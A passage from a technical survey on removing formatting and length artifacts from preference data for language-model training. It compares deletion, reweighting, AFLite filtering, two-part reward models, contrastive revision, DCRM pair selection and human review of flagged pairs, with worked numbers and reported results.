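Curci and colleagues showed that opposite patterns in different subjects can cancel out, so a dataset can be balanced overall but still biased within each subject. Filtering can create such patterns. Suppose a dataset has 500 pairs about mathematics and 500 of casual conversation, and the chosen response has more bullets in 450 of the mathematics pairs and 250 of the conversation pairs. Randomly deleting 400 of these 700 pairs balances the dataset overall, but leaves a split of about 193 to 50 in mathematics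 and 107 to 250 in conversation. The response with more bullets is now the chosen one in 79% of mathematics pairs, while the response with fewer is chosen in 70% of conversation pairs, which had no bias before. Taking all 400 deletions from mathematics would balance both subjects but leave only 100 mathematics pairs.

*BA-DPO* (2026) reports a case of overshoot caused by a length penalty in the training loss rather than by deleting pairs. On MultiPref, a dataset with human labels, standard DPO made answers longer than the reference model's by 96 tokens at 0.5 billion parameters and 68 tokens at 8 billion. R-DPO, which adds the penalty, removed 77–89% of this increase. But on held-out pairs that differed in length, the R-DPO models preferred the shorter response. Their answers were still longer than the reference model's, so average length alone would not have revealed the reversal.

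The paper's proposed method learns how strongly to correct for length. The learned strength was between 0.69 and 0.81, below the 0.99 that results from counting every win by a longer response as bias. Some longer answers are better, so a full correction would penalize them unfairly.

### Reweighting instead of deleting

A developer can also keep all 1,000 pairs and give each of the 700 a weight of 3/7. The two groups then have equal total weight, and the first training update is the same on average as after deleting 400 pairs at random. The advantage is that every pair still contributes its content. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size,

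n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²,

where w is the weight of each pair. Here it is 600² / (700 · (3/7)² + 300) = 840, compared with 600 after deletion.

*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) cites Sagawa and colleagues, who studied models with more parameters than they need to fit the data. They recommend deleting examples from the larger group rather than giving the smaller group more weight, because deletion leads to lower error on the group where the model does worst. One possible reason is that such a model can eventually fit every example, whatever its weight.

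Neither method can balance a feature that favors the chosen response in every pair. *Style-Debiased DPO* studies a dataset close to this case, in which every chosen response is a reference answer and every rejected response is the model's own answer to the same question. About two thirds of the model's answers were factually correct, so those pairs differ mainly in style. Deleting them would not remove the style signal, because the remaining pairs differ in style in the same way.

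The paper illustrates this with five pairs: two differ in both fact and style, and three differ only in style. If each difference contributes one unit to the first update, the total is 5 units of style and 2 of fact. Deleting the three style-only pairs leaves 2 units of each. The proposed method instead swaps the labels of those three pairs and gives each a weight of 2/3, so the style total is 2 − 3 · (2/3) = 0 and the fact total is still 2. If a share p of the pairs differ in fact, each swapped pair gets a weight of p / (1 − p).

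The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and only if every pair has the same style difference. The method still improved accuracy on questions about the source texts, while ordinary DPO with the same chosen responses did not.

### AFLite: a filter that finds its own features

Bullets are easy to count, but a developer may not know which features to balance. AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, deletes examples that simple classifiers find too predictable, without a list of features. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced it for a set of commonsense problems, and Le Bras and colleagues tested it on other datasets. It works as follows:

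1. Train a language model on a small random sample of the data, then set that sample aside. Use the model to convert each remaining example into a list of numbers.
2. Split the remaining examples at random many times. For each split, train a linear classifier on one part and use it to predict the labels in the other.
3. Score each example by the share of its held-out predictions that were correct.
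4. Delete the highest-scoring examples, up to a fixed number per round, if their scores reach a threshold.
5. Return to step 2. Stop when too few examples reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a chosen minimum size.

Le Bras and colleagues applied this to SNLI, the dataset in which the hypothesis alone is often enough to predict the label, and cut it from 550,000 examples to 182,000. They tested models on sentence pairs in which the hypothesis reuses words from the premise but does not follow from it. Averaged over three types of such pairs, accuracy was about 46% after training on the full dataset and 60% after training on the filtered one. Training on a random subset of the same size gave 30%, so the gain came from the choice of examples. On several other tests, models trained on the filtered data did no better than those trained on the full dataset.

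A stricter version of the filter left 92,000 examples. Accuracy when predicting from the hypothesis alone fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, so the artifacts weakened but probably did not disappear. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may delete examples that are easy for legitimate reasons.

The main criticism is that the result depends on the model used for filtering. RoBERTa, a language model, scored 78.9% on SNLI when it was filtered with older word vectors, 71.4% when it was filtered with BERT, and 62.6% when it was filtered with RoBERTa itself. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, repeated the filtering with 18 models on the test sets of four tasks. The ranking of the tested models changed with the filtering model. The filtered sets also contained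 too many examples on which annotators had disagreed.

The weakest models scored poorly on sets filtered with weak models. Phang and colleagues suggest that a weak filter may keep the examples that contradict rules of thumb, so a model that relies on those rules does worse than chance. This would be the same overshoot as in the bullet example. Their experiments concern test sets, so they do not measure how much harm the overshoot does in training.

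Because preference labels are noisy, a filter that tends to keep disputed examples can raise the share of wrong labels. Suppose that 10% of the labels in the 1,000 pairs are wrong, regardless of which response has bullets. The correct labels would then have to split 750 to 250 to produce the observed split of 700 to 300. About 75 of the 300 apparent counterexamples would be mislabelled, compared with about 25 of the other 700 pairs. Deleting 400 of those 700 at random would raise the share of wrong labels from 10% to about 14%.

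AFLite's classifiers can also use content, because the lists of numbers represent the whole text. On preference data, AFLite could therefore delete pairs in which one answer is plainly wrong. Giving the classifiers only surface counts would avoid this but would again require a feature list.

### Filtering the Reddit data by length

In the checklist paper, Zhang and colleagues used a much simpler filter on the Reddit dataset SHP. They removed every pair in which one response was at least about twice as long as the other, which cut the data from 199,000 pairs to 110,000. They then trained Mistral-7B with DPO.

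The average answer shrank from 108.8 to 56.6 words, and preference accuracy fell by only 0.11%. Preference accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Reward accuracy, which compares DPO's implicit rewards, stayed about the same.

This filter ignores which response won, so it is less likely to reverse the length bias than deleting only pairs where the longer response won. But it also removes useful counterexamples, in which a much shorter response was preferred. The filter makes sense because length predicted the label more often when the difference in length was larger. Length may still predict the label among the remaining pairs, though, and Zhang and colleagues do not report measuring this after filtering.

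They also did not compare the filtered data with 110,000 randomly chosen pairs, so some of the shortening could come from training on less data. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because length dropped by nearly half. Neither accuracy measure shows whether the shorter answers were as useful. Preference accuracy is particularly hard to interpret because each additional word lowers a response's probability, which favors short responses regardless of quality.

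### Deleting formatted pairs or penalizing the correlation

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang and colleagues compared deleting pairs with changing the reward model. They started with the UltraFeedback pairs from their earlier experiments, on which a reward model had learned to favor bold text and lists. Deleting every pair in which either response contained bold text or a list removed 57% of the data.

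The alternative keeps all the pairs and splits the reward into two parts, r_A for quality and r_D for format. During training, the sum of the two has to explain the labels:

L_rank = −log σ(r_A(y_w) + r_D(y_w) − r_A(y_l) − r_D(y_l)).

A second loss term separates them. Let n be the number of bold words or list items in a response, and let ρ be the correlation across a batch of responses. The term is

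L_corr = |ρ(r_A, n)| − ρ(r_D, n).

Minimizing L_corr pushes the correlation between r_A and formatting towards zero and the correlation between r_D and formatting towards one. Training adds L_corr, multiplied by a constant, once for the chosen responses in the batch and once for the rejected ones. After training, the developer discards r_D and uses r_A as the reward. The paper says that the evaluation used r_D, but this is probably a misprint, since the evaluated reward hardly depended on formatting and r_D is trained to correlate with it.

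The last four columns give accuracy on the parts of RewardBench after the researchers removed test pairs in which only one response had the format.

| Training | Chooses bold | Chooses lists | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, ordinary reward | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3 | 71.4 | 83.1 | 85.1 |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2 | 64.4 | 75.5 | 81.4 |
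| All pairs, two-part reward | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2 | 72.8 | 82.9 | 89.7 |

Both methods nearly eliminated the preference for formatting, but deletion lowered every accuracy score by 3.7 to 7.6 points. The two-part reward kept accuracy close to the original or above it.

The two-part reward needed an adjustment for bold text, which is so rare in UltraFeedback that many batches contain none, making the correlation unstable. With the standard version, removing the bold preference cut Chat accuracy to 84.2, a worse result than deletion gave. Zhang and colleagues then grouped pairs by whether they contained bold text and skipped L_corr for batches without it, which brought Chat accuracy back to 98.0.

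They conclude that "passive data filtering is not sufficient" and attribute the loss of accuracy to the smaller dataset. That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by deleting 57% of the pairs at random. If random deletion caused the same loss, dataset size would be the cause. If it caused a smaller loss, the deleted pairs must have been especially useful. The second explanation is also plausible, because people often want lists for instructions and comparisons, so deleting pairs with lists removes many of those tasks from training.

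Other experiments don't settle the question. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares two ways of choosing which pairs to discard. When the researchers discarded 20% or 40% of pairs, the two methods produced models that followed instructions almost equally well. When they discarded 90%, performance fell sharply with both. Very heavy deletion can therefore do harm, but 57% is much less than 90%, and the experiment did not measure reward model accuracy.

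Zhang and colleagues' filter also deleted far more pairs than needed for balance. In their audit of UltraFeedback, lists were only 6.6 percentage points more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones, so deleting 6.6% of the pairs, all with a list only in the chosen response, would reduce the predictive accuracy of lists to 50%. The experiment used a different selection from UltraFeedback, so the exact share may differ, but it would probably be far below the 57% that the filter deleted.

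Balanced deletion might leave a slight preference for lists, for example because the number of list items still predicts the label. The experiment shows that deleting all formatted pairs has significant drawbacks, but not that a carefully balanced filter would fail.

### Which predictable pairs are worth keeping

Some pairs are easy to predict because one answer is clearly better, and a filter that deletes them discards useful examples. In the checklist paper, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a pair's usefulness varies with its PVI, which measures how much the text helps a model predict the pair's label. They sorted UltraFeedback into five groups of 12,000 pairs by PVI and trained Mistral-7B with DPO on each. The groups with middle and middle-to-high PVI gave the highest reward accuracy on held-out data, and the group with the lowest PVI gave the lowest accuracy.

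This is evidence against deleting every pair that a classifier predicts correctly. It is weaker evidence against deleting only the most predictable pairs, since the group with the highest PVI was less useful than the groups just below it. The middle fifth of pairs was not especially easy either. About 44% of all pairs had negative PVI, so the middle fifth starts slightly below zero and includes pairs on which the model was close to undecided.

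The PVI values also came from a model given the full text, so a high value can reflect bullets, an obvious factual error in the rejected response, or both. A direct test would group pairs by the PVI of a surface-only classifier and, within each group, compare pairs that differ greatly in content with pairs that differ little.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, found a similar pattern using quality scores. They had a language model rate responses from 0 to 9, then trained with DPO on pairs with different score gaps. Moderate gaps of 2 or 3 points worked best, especially when the responses scored highly. A filter based on the score gap could still leave a strong artifact in the data, because the gap measures judged quality, not surface predictability.

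Some filters delete the hardest pairs instead. Zhang and colleagues removed pairs with negative PVI from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which cut the dataset from 43,000 pairs to 35,000. This time they included a random control. Reward accuracy was 72.7% with all pairs, 73.5% after filtering and 71.4% after randomly deleting the same number of pairs. The filter probably removed many mislabelled pairs.

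The same filter could make artifacts worse. In the bullet example, a model that relied on bullets would assign negative PVI to the 300 counterexamples. Deleting them would leave 700 pairs in which bullets predict every label. An ordinary held-out set might not reveal the problem, because bullets would still predict 70% of its labels.

Scores taken immediately after preference training can also give the wrong impression of a filter's value. In the unfiltered data for *Olmo 3*, the chosen response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in about a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs. Controlling for length during DPO made the model's answers much shorter and lowered its benchmark scores at that stage. But after reinforcement learning, the length-controlled model performed better than the one without length control. *Olmo 3* also reports that reinforcement learning progressed more reliably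 from the length-controlled model. Starting with shorter answers may itself have helped, so this result doesn't show that the model had learned more about content from the preference pairs.

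## Rewriting pairs and sending them to human review

Deleting a pair to get rid of its bullets also discards whatever a model could learn from it about content. Rewriting removes the formatting difference and keeps the content difference. This works for confounded pairs, where one response also has better content, but not for surface-only pairs, whose responses become identical once their formatting matches.

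### Two ways to rewrite a pair

Suppose a user asks how to get blood out of a cotton shirt. The correct response in the pair recommends cold water, because heat sets the stain, and it is also the only response with bullets.

| Version | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Original | • Rinse the stain in cold water. • Rub in some soap. • Wash as usual. | Soak the shirt in hot water for an hour, then wash it as usual. |
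| Matched formats | Rinse the stain in cold water, rub in some soap, then wash as usual. | Soak the shirt in hot water for an hour, then wash it as usual. |
| Contrastive revision | Soak the shirt in cold water for an hour, then wash it as usual. | Soak the shirt in hot water for an hour, then wash it as usual. |

Format matching puts both responses into the same format without changing their content. Both plain versions here have 14 words, so neither bullets nor length reveals the label. The responses still differ in several ways. For example, only one mentions soap.

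Contrastive revision starts from one response and changes only the relevant content. Here the reviser corrected one word of the rejected response, and the result became the new chosen response. The two responses now differ only in the water temperature, so nothing else can explain the label. However, a model can no longer learn anything about soap from this pair, and the method depends on a reviser that can supply the right answer.

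Converting every pair to prose would remove all lists from the data, so the model would never train on a pair in which a well-formatted wrong answer is rejected. A developer can avoid this by putting both responses in prose for some pairs and in bullets for others. If the user asked for a list, both responses should have one.

Rewriting models also add their own stylistic patterns, which become new artifacts if the model edits only the chosen or only the rejected responses. Suppose a model puts the word "simply" into 30% of the responses it edits, while 2% of other responses contain it. If the model edits every chosen response and no rejected one, that word alone predicts 64% of the labels, by the formula of Curci and colleagues.

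Such marks can affect a model trained on the pairs. In a pilot experiment, Huang and Goyal trained LLaMA-2-7B with DPO on pairs where Gemma-2-9B wrote every chosen response and Mistral-7B wrote every rejected one. After training, the model used more emojis, bold text and bullets. Its raw win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark fell from 10.4% to 9.0%, although its length-adjusted win rate rose slightly. The pairs weren't made by rewriting, but as in one-sided revision, each label had its own writer.

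The simplest protection is to pass both responses through the same rewriter, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with their counterfactual pairs. With contrastive revision, a developer can correct a wrong response in half the pairs and insert an error into a right one in the other half, so that the edited response is the preferred one in only half the pairs. Deliberate errors may still look different from corrections, so the developer should train a new surface-only classifier on the rewritten pairs and check that its accuracy is close to 50%.

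### Training on revised responses

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of contrastive revision in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo revised each answer to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging. Each preference pair used the revision as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one.

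They compared these pairs with three other datasets built on the same prompts. In the first, GPT-4 Turbo chose between two of Llama's answers. The second reused UltraFeedback answers from other models, along with the existing judgments of those answers. In the third, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a new answer, which they always treated as better than Llama's.

They trained Llama on each dataset with several methods, including DPO and a new one called APO-zero. DPO only has to widen the gap between the implicit rewards of the two responses, and can do so even while both become less likely. APO-zero pushes each reward in a fixed direction, with the loss

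L = −σ(r̂(x, y_w)) + σ(r̂(x, y_l)),

so the chosen response should become more likely and the rejected one less likely.

The table gives the average change in score, in percentage points, over 18 checkpoints on one version of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of questions with known answers. Word overlap is the percentage of distinct tokens in the pair that appear in both responses.

| Dataset | Word overlap | Change with DPO | Change with APO-zero |
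|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo revises Llama's answer | 43.1% | −1.68 | +2.93 |
| GPT-4 Turbo judges two Llama answers | 39.1% | +0.56 | +0.02 |
| Judged answers from other models | 18.1% | −0.74 | −1.99 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's fresh answer always wins | 24.4% | −6.94 | −2.72 |

The most informative comparison is between the revised answers and the fresh ones. GPT-4 Turbo produced every chosen response in both datasets, so authorship revealed the label equally well in each. Yet training on the revisions gave much better results with both methods. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the closer match between the chosen and rejected responses.

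The advantage of revisions over ordinary judging is less certain. The best checkpoint trained on revisions gained 7.65 points, compared with 4.65 for the best one trained on judged Llama answers. But each was picked as the highest of many scores on the same test, so both figures are probably too high. With DPO, revisions did worse than judging on this version of the benchmark and about equally well on a later one. On AlpacaEval, the best result came from judged answers.

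The revisions were also far from minimal. They overlapped with the originals only slightly more than two separate answers from Llama overlapped with each other, and the average edit distance was 1,108 characters. Asking a reviser for clearer and more engaging text encourages it to change style as well as content. After APO-zero training on the revisions, Llama's answers were 520 characters longer. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest that a developer could tell the reviser not to add length, but they did not test this or measure how well surface features alone distinguish a revision from its original.

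### DCRM: selecting pairs instead of rewriting them

A developer with several responses to each prompt may be able to find a close pair without rewriting anything. Huang and Goyal score candidate pairs with the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM), which divides the difference in judged quality by the total difference between the responses:

DCRM = [σ(r_Δ) − 0.5] / (e_Δ + p_Δ + 1).

Here r_Δ is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, as scored by the reward model ArmoRM. The edit distance e_Δ counts the tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other. The last quantity, p_Δ, is the absolute difference between the log-probabilities that the starting model gives to the two responses. A pair scores highly if the chosen response has a much higher reward and the two texts are otherwise similar.

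The selection method, best-of-N-squared pairing, scores every combination of the available responses and keeps the one with the highest DCRM. Five responses from each of two models, for example, give 25 combinations. The more common method pairs the highest-reward response with the lowest-reward one.

The table compares the two methods on the same pools of responses, using length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval after DPO. Before training, the win rates were 12.6% for LLaMA-2-7B and 14.2% for Llama-3.2-1B.

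| Trained model | Source of responses | Largest reward gap | Highest DCRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | Itself | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Mistral | 15.5% | 17.4% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Gemma and Mistral | 16.2% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Itself | 22.8% | 24.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Mistral | 19.4% | 21.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma and Mistral | 21.7% | 24.5% |

DCRM did at least as well in every row, though some of the gains are small. The paper's main results show larger gains for the Gemma and Mistral pool because the baseline there had only one response from each model. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark judged by a model, LLaMA-2-7B did slightly worse with DCRM for two of the three sources. Across datasets, the correlation between average DCRM and the improvement from training was 0.59 on AlpacaEval, 0.49 on Arena-Hard and 0.20 on MT-Bench, which tests longer conversations.

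Similarity alone is not enough to choose good pairs. When Huang and Goyal removed the reward gap from the formula and chose the most similar pair of LLaMA-2's own answers, the win rate fell from 22.4% to 14.8%. Many of the most similar pairs probably had no useful difference in content.

DCRM can also favor artifacts, because its numerator depends on a reward model, and ArmoRM strongly prefers bold text. Suppose two responses differ only in bold text, with a reward gap of 0.01, an edit distance of 4 and a log-probability difference of 5. Their DCRM is 0.0025 / 10, or 0.00025. Suppose another pair differs in content, with a reward gap of 0.04, an edit distance of 400 and a log-probability difference of 59. Its DCRM is about 0.01 / 460, or 0.00002, so the pair that differs only in bold text scores more than ten times as high. Scoring both responses as plain text would remove this error, but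 not a reward model's preference for length or tone.

### A score for how well a response fits the prompt

A rewrite can drift away from the user's question. A score from the causal-decomposition method of Lu and colleagues might detect this, although they use it to train reward models, not to rewrite pairs. Their causal model assumes that a response reflects both the prompt's intent and artifacts unrelated to the prompt, such as wordiness. They train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the response alone. The score is the squared reconstruction error, so a lower score means a closer fit.

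To help the decoder ignore style, they trained it on 20,000 prompts with four responses each, three of them from different language models. The four responses vary in style, so whatever they have in common probably comes from the prompt.

Lu and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 300 chosen responses, making half longer and half more sycophantic while keeping the facts. The decoder gave the original a better score than the rewrite in 87.7% of cases. The figure was 79.3% for a decoder trained on one response per prompt and 83.3% for one trained on 80,000 prompts with one response each, so varied responses helped more than extra prompts.

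None of these rewrites tested bullets or headings. Every comparison also paired an original with a rewrite, so GPT-4o-mini's writing habits may explain part of the result.

When the decoder compared chosen responses with rejected ones, it was right 48.7% of the time, which is no better than guessing, so it can help check whether a rewrite is still on topic, but not whether it is correct. For example, advice to use hot water on a bloodstain fits the prompt about as well as advice to use cold water.

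Adding the score to the reward model's training loss raised accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8% for Gemma-2-9B, and from 72.5% to 74.5% for Gemma-2-2B. Accuracy on safety questions fell by 1.5 and 4.2 points, probably because a refusal fits a harmful prompt poorly. The drop occurred even though Lu and colleagues switched the score off for pairs where the chosen response fitted the prompt much worse than the rejected one.

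They tested length more carefully by lengthening a response and then shortening the result, so that both versions were rewrites. The ordinary 9B reward model favored one length, presumably the longer, in about 75% of pairs. With the added score, the split was 52 to 48.

### Which pairs a person should read

People can establish that a label is right, which a rewriting model or a score cannot do. Their time is limited, so the four-way sorting can help decide which pairs they read.

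| Kind of pair | Pairs to send to a reviewer | Question for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained | All | Is the label wrong, or did the content check miss a difference? |
| Surface-only | All, or a sample if there are many | Is the content really the same? |
| Counterexample | A sample, plus any that the developer plans to change | Is the label right? |
| Confounded | A sample before and after rewriting | Does the content support the label, and did the rewrite preserve it? |

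Confounded pairs are often the largest group, and many have correct labels. Having people confirm all those labels would be expensive and wouldn't separate format from content, so it makes more sense to rewrite these pairs automatically and check a sample. Counterexample pairs each deserve more attention because they are more likely to be mislabelled.

### What the reviewer sees and decides

The reviewer should see the prompt and the two responses in random order, but not the original label, the writers' names or the classifier's prediction, since any of these could influence the decision.

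Formatting could also influence a reviewer's judgment, since people tend to prefer lists even when the content is nearly the same. A reviewer with this preference would confirm the labels that the review is meant to check. One precaution is to show both responses as plain text and require a reason based on content, such as a false claim, a missing step or a failure to follow the request, rather than accept "it reads better."

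Showing responses in plain text hides bullets, bold and headings, but not length, tone or an opening apology. It can also remove meaning that the formatting carried, so after recording a choice, the reviewer can look at the original versions and report whether the formatting carried information or the user had asked for it.

The reviewer then makes one of five decisions:

- **Keep** the pair if the content supports the label and the formatting doesn't give the label away.
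- **Relabel** it if the rejected response has better content. A second reviewer should agree, since a mistaken change adds a wrong label.
- **Mark it as a tie** if neither response has better content.
- **Rewrite** it if the label is right but the formats differ.
- **Drop** it if the prompt makes no sense, both responses are unusable or the reviewers can't settle the question.

A tie can be more useful than a deletion. With m as the margin between the two scores, a tied pair can enter training with the loss

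L_tie = −½ log σ(m) − ½ log σ(−m).

This is the average loss for a label decided by a coin toss, and it pulls the two scores together. If a tied pair were deleted, the model would learn nothing about formatting from it.

Requiring a reason doesn't guarantee that the reason led to the decision, because a reviewer who likes long answers can justify the choice afterwards. A developer could measure the remaining bias by randomly assigning reviewers to see the same pairs either formatted or as plain text. If reviewers who see the formatting choose the bulleted response more often than those who see plain text, formatting is influencing their decisions.

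### The workload for 10,000 pairs

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 of 10,000 pairs are surface-only. A detector flags 80% of them but also 15% of the other 9,000.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface-only | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Different content | 1,350 | 7,650 | 9,000 |
| Total | 2,150 | 7,850 | 10,000 |

Only 37% of the flagged pairs are really surface-only. At two minutes per pair, reading every flagged pair takes about 72 hours, compared with 333 hours for the whole dataset.

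Deleting every flagged pair without review would discard 1,350 pairs with real content differences. If reviewers classify 90% of each type correctly, they keep 1,215 of those pairs and remove 720 of the 800 surface-only pairs. Review takes about three and a half minutes for each useful pair saved, so it is worthwhile only if producing a replacement pair would take longer.

Fewer false alarms would help reviewers more than a higher detection rate. Cutting the false alarm rate from 15% to 5% reduces the flagged pairs to 1,250, of which 64% are surface-only. Raising the detection rate from 80% to 95% instead increases them to 2,300, of which 41% are surface-only. The share of flagged pairs that are surface-only also falls when such pairs are rarer in the dataset. If only 300 of the 10,000 pairs were surface-only, the original detector would flag 1,695 pairs, and only 14% of those would be surface-only.

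Reviewers also need to read some unflagged pairs to estimate how many surface-only pairs the detector missed. In a random sample of 200, they would expect to find about five. The 95% interval for the share of unflagged pairs that are surface-only would then run from about 1% to 6%, or roughly 80 to 450 pairs.

### Evidence on flagging and review

The studies below test or use parts of this process. None compares models trained on preference data with and without review of flagged pairs.

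The most useful figures come from *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026). The researchers generated pairs of customer-service conversations by instructing an agent to perform well, acceptably or badly on a criterion such as friendliness, and they labelled each pair according to those instructions. Two small language models then judged each pair in turn, and the researchers kept a pair only if both models agreed with its label.

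To check this filter, six people judged 150 unfiltered pairs, three to a pair. The majority agreed with the label in 73.3% of all pairs and in 84.6% of the 104 that passed the filter. The 95% intervals (66–80% and 76–90%) overlap, but that doesn't rule out a real improvement, because the 104 pairs are also among the 150.

A reviewer would have received the 46 pairs that the two judges rejected. People agreed with the original label in 14 of the 36 pairs rejected by the first judge and in eight of the 10 others rejected by the second. Taking the human majority as correct, the filter caught 24 of 40 wrong labels (60%) and falsely flagged 22 of 110 right ones (20%). Both rates are worse than the invented ones above. If a detector of surface-only pairs had the same rates, it would flag 2,400 of the 10,000 pairs, and only a quarter of those would be surface-only.

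Chang and colleagues replaced rejected pairs with newly generated conversations and sent none of the rejected pairs to human review. Their filter looked for wrong labels, so its rates may not apply to a filter for surface-only pairs. Still, the results suggest reviewing the first judge's flags first, since 61% of its rejections had wrong labels, compared with only two of the second judge's ten rejections.

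*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) used both a classifier and human review to check edited images. To test whether the internal features of vision models match human concepts, the researchers made pairs of images that were meant to differ in only one respect. An image model changed one attribute of a bird, such as its breast pattern, or removed one kind of object from a scene. A classifier checked the edits. The researchers manually curated the failures among the bird images and inspected every pair they kept of the more complex scenes.

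Reviewing the pairs that pass the classifier can catch errors it missed, which reviewers would not find if they checked only the pairs that fail. Preference datasets need this review too, because an edit that removes bullets may also change a claim. But comparing the claims in two long responses takes much longer than checking whether an umbrella has disappeared from an image, which a person can often see at a glance.

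People did the rating, writing and reviewing for the expert-built dataset in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*. Seven experts rated model responses as great, acceptable or unacceptable and kept only the prompts that had produced at least one unacceptable response. For each one, they then wrote a new answer, edited an existing one or adapted material from outside sources. Senior team leads reviewed and validated the data. The unacceptable responses later became rejected responses in preference pairs.

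In a blind comparison on 150 new prompts, experts preferred the model trained on the curated answers in 51.3% of judgments and the baseline in 14.4%. Adding the preference pairs brought a smaller gain that was not statistically significant (p = 0.166). Experts preferred the resulting model in 28.0% of judgments and the model without the pairs in 20.9%. The gain may have been smaller because the pairs reused curated answers the model had already learned from.

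Neither result isolates the effect of review, because there was no comparison with unreviewed data. Checking the content carefully also doesn't prevent artifacts here, because the split described earlier between expert and model authors could still reveal the label.
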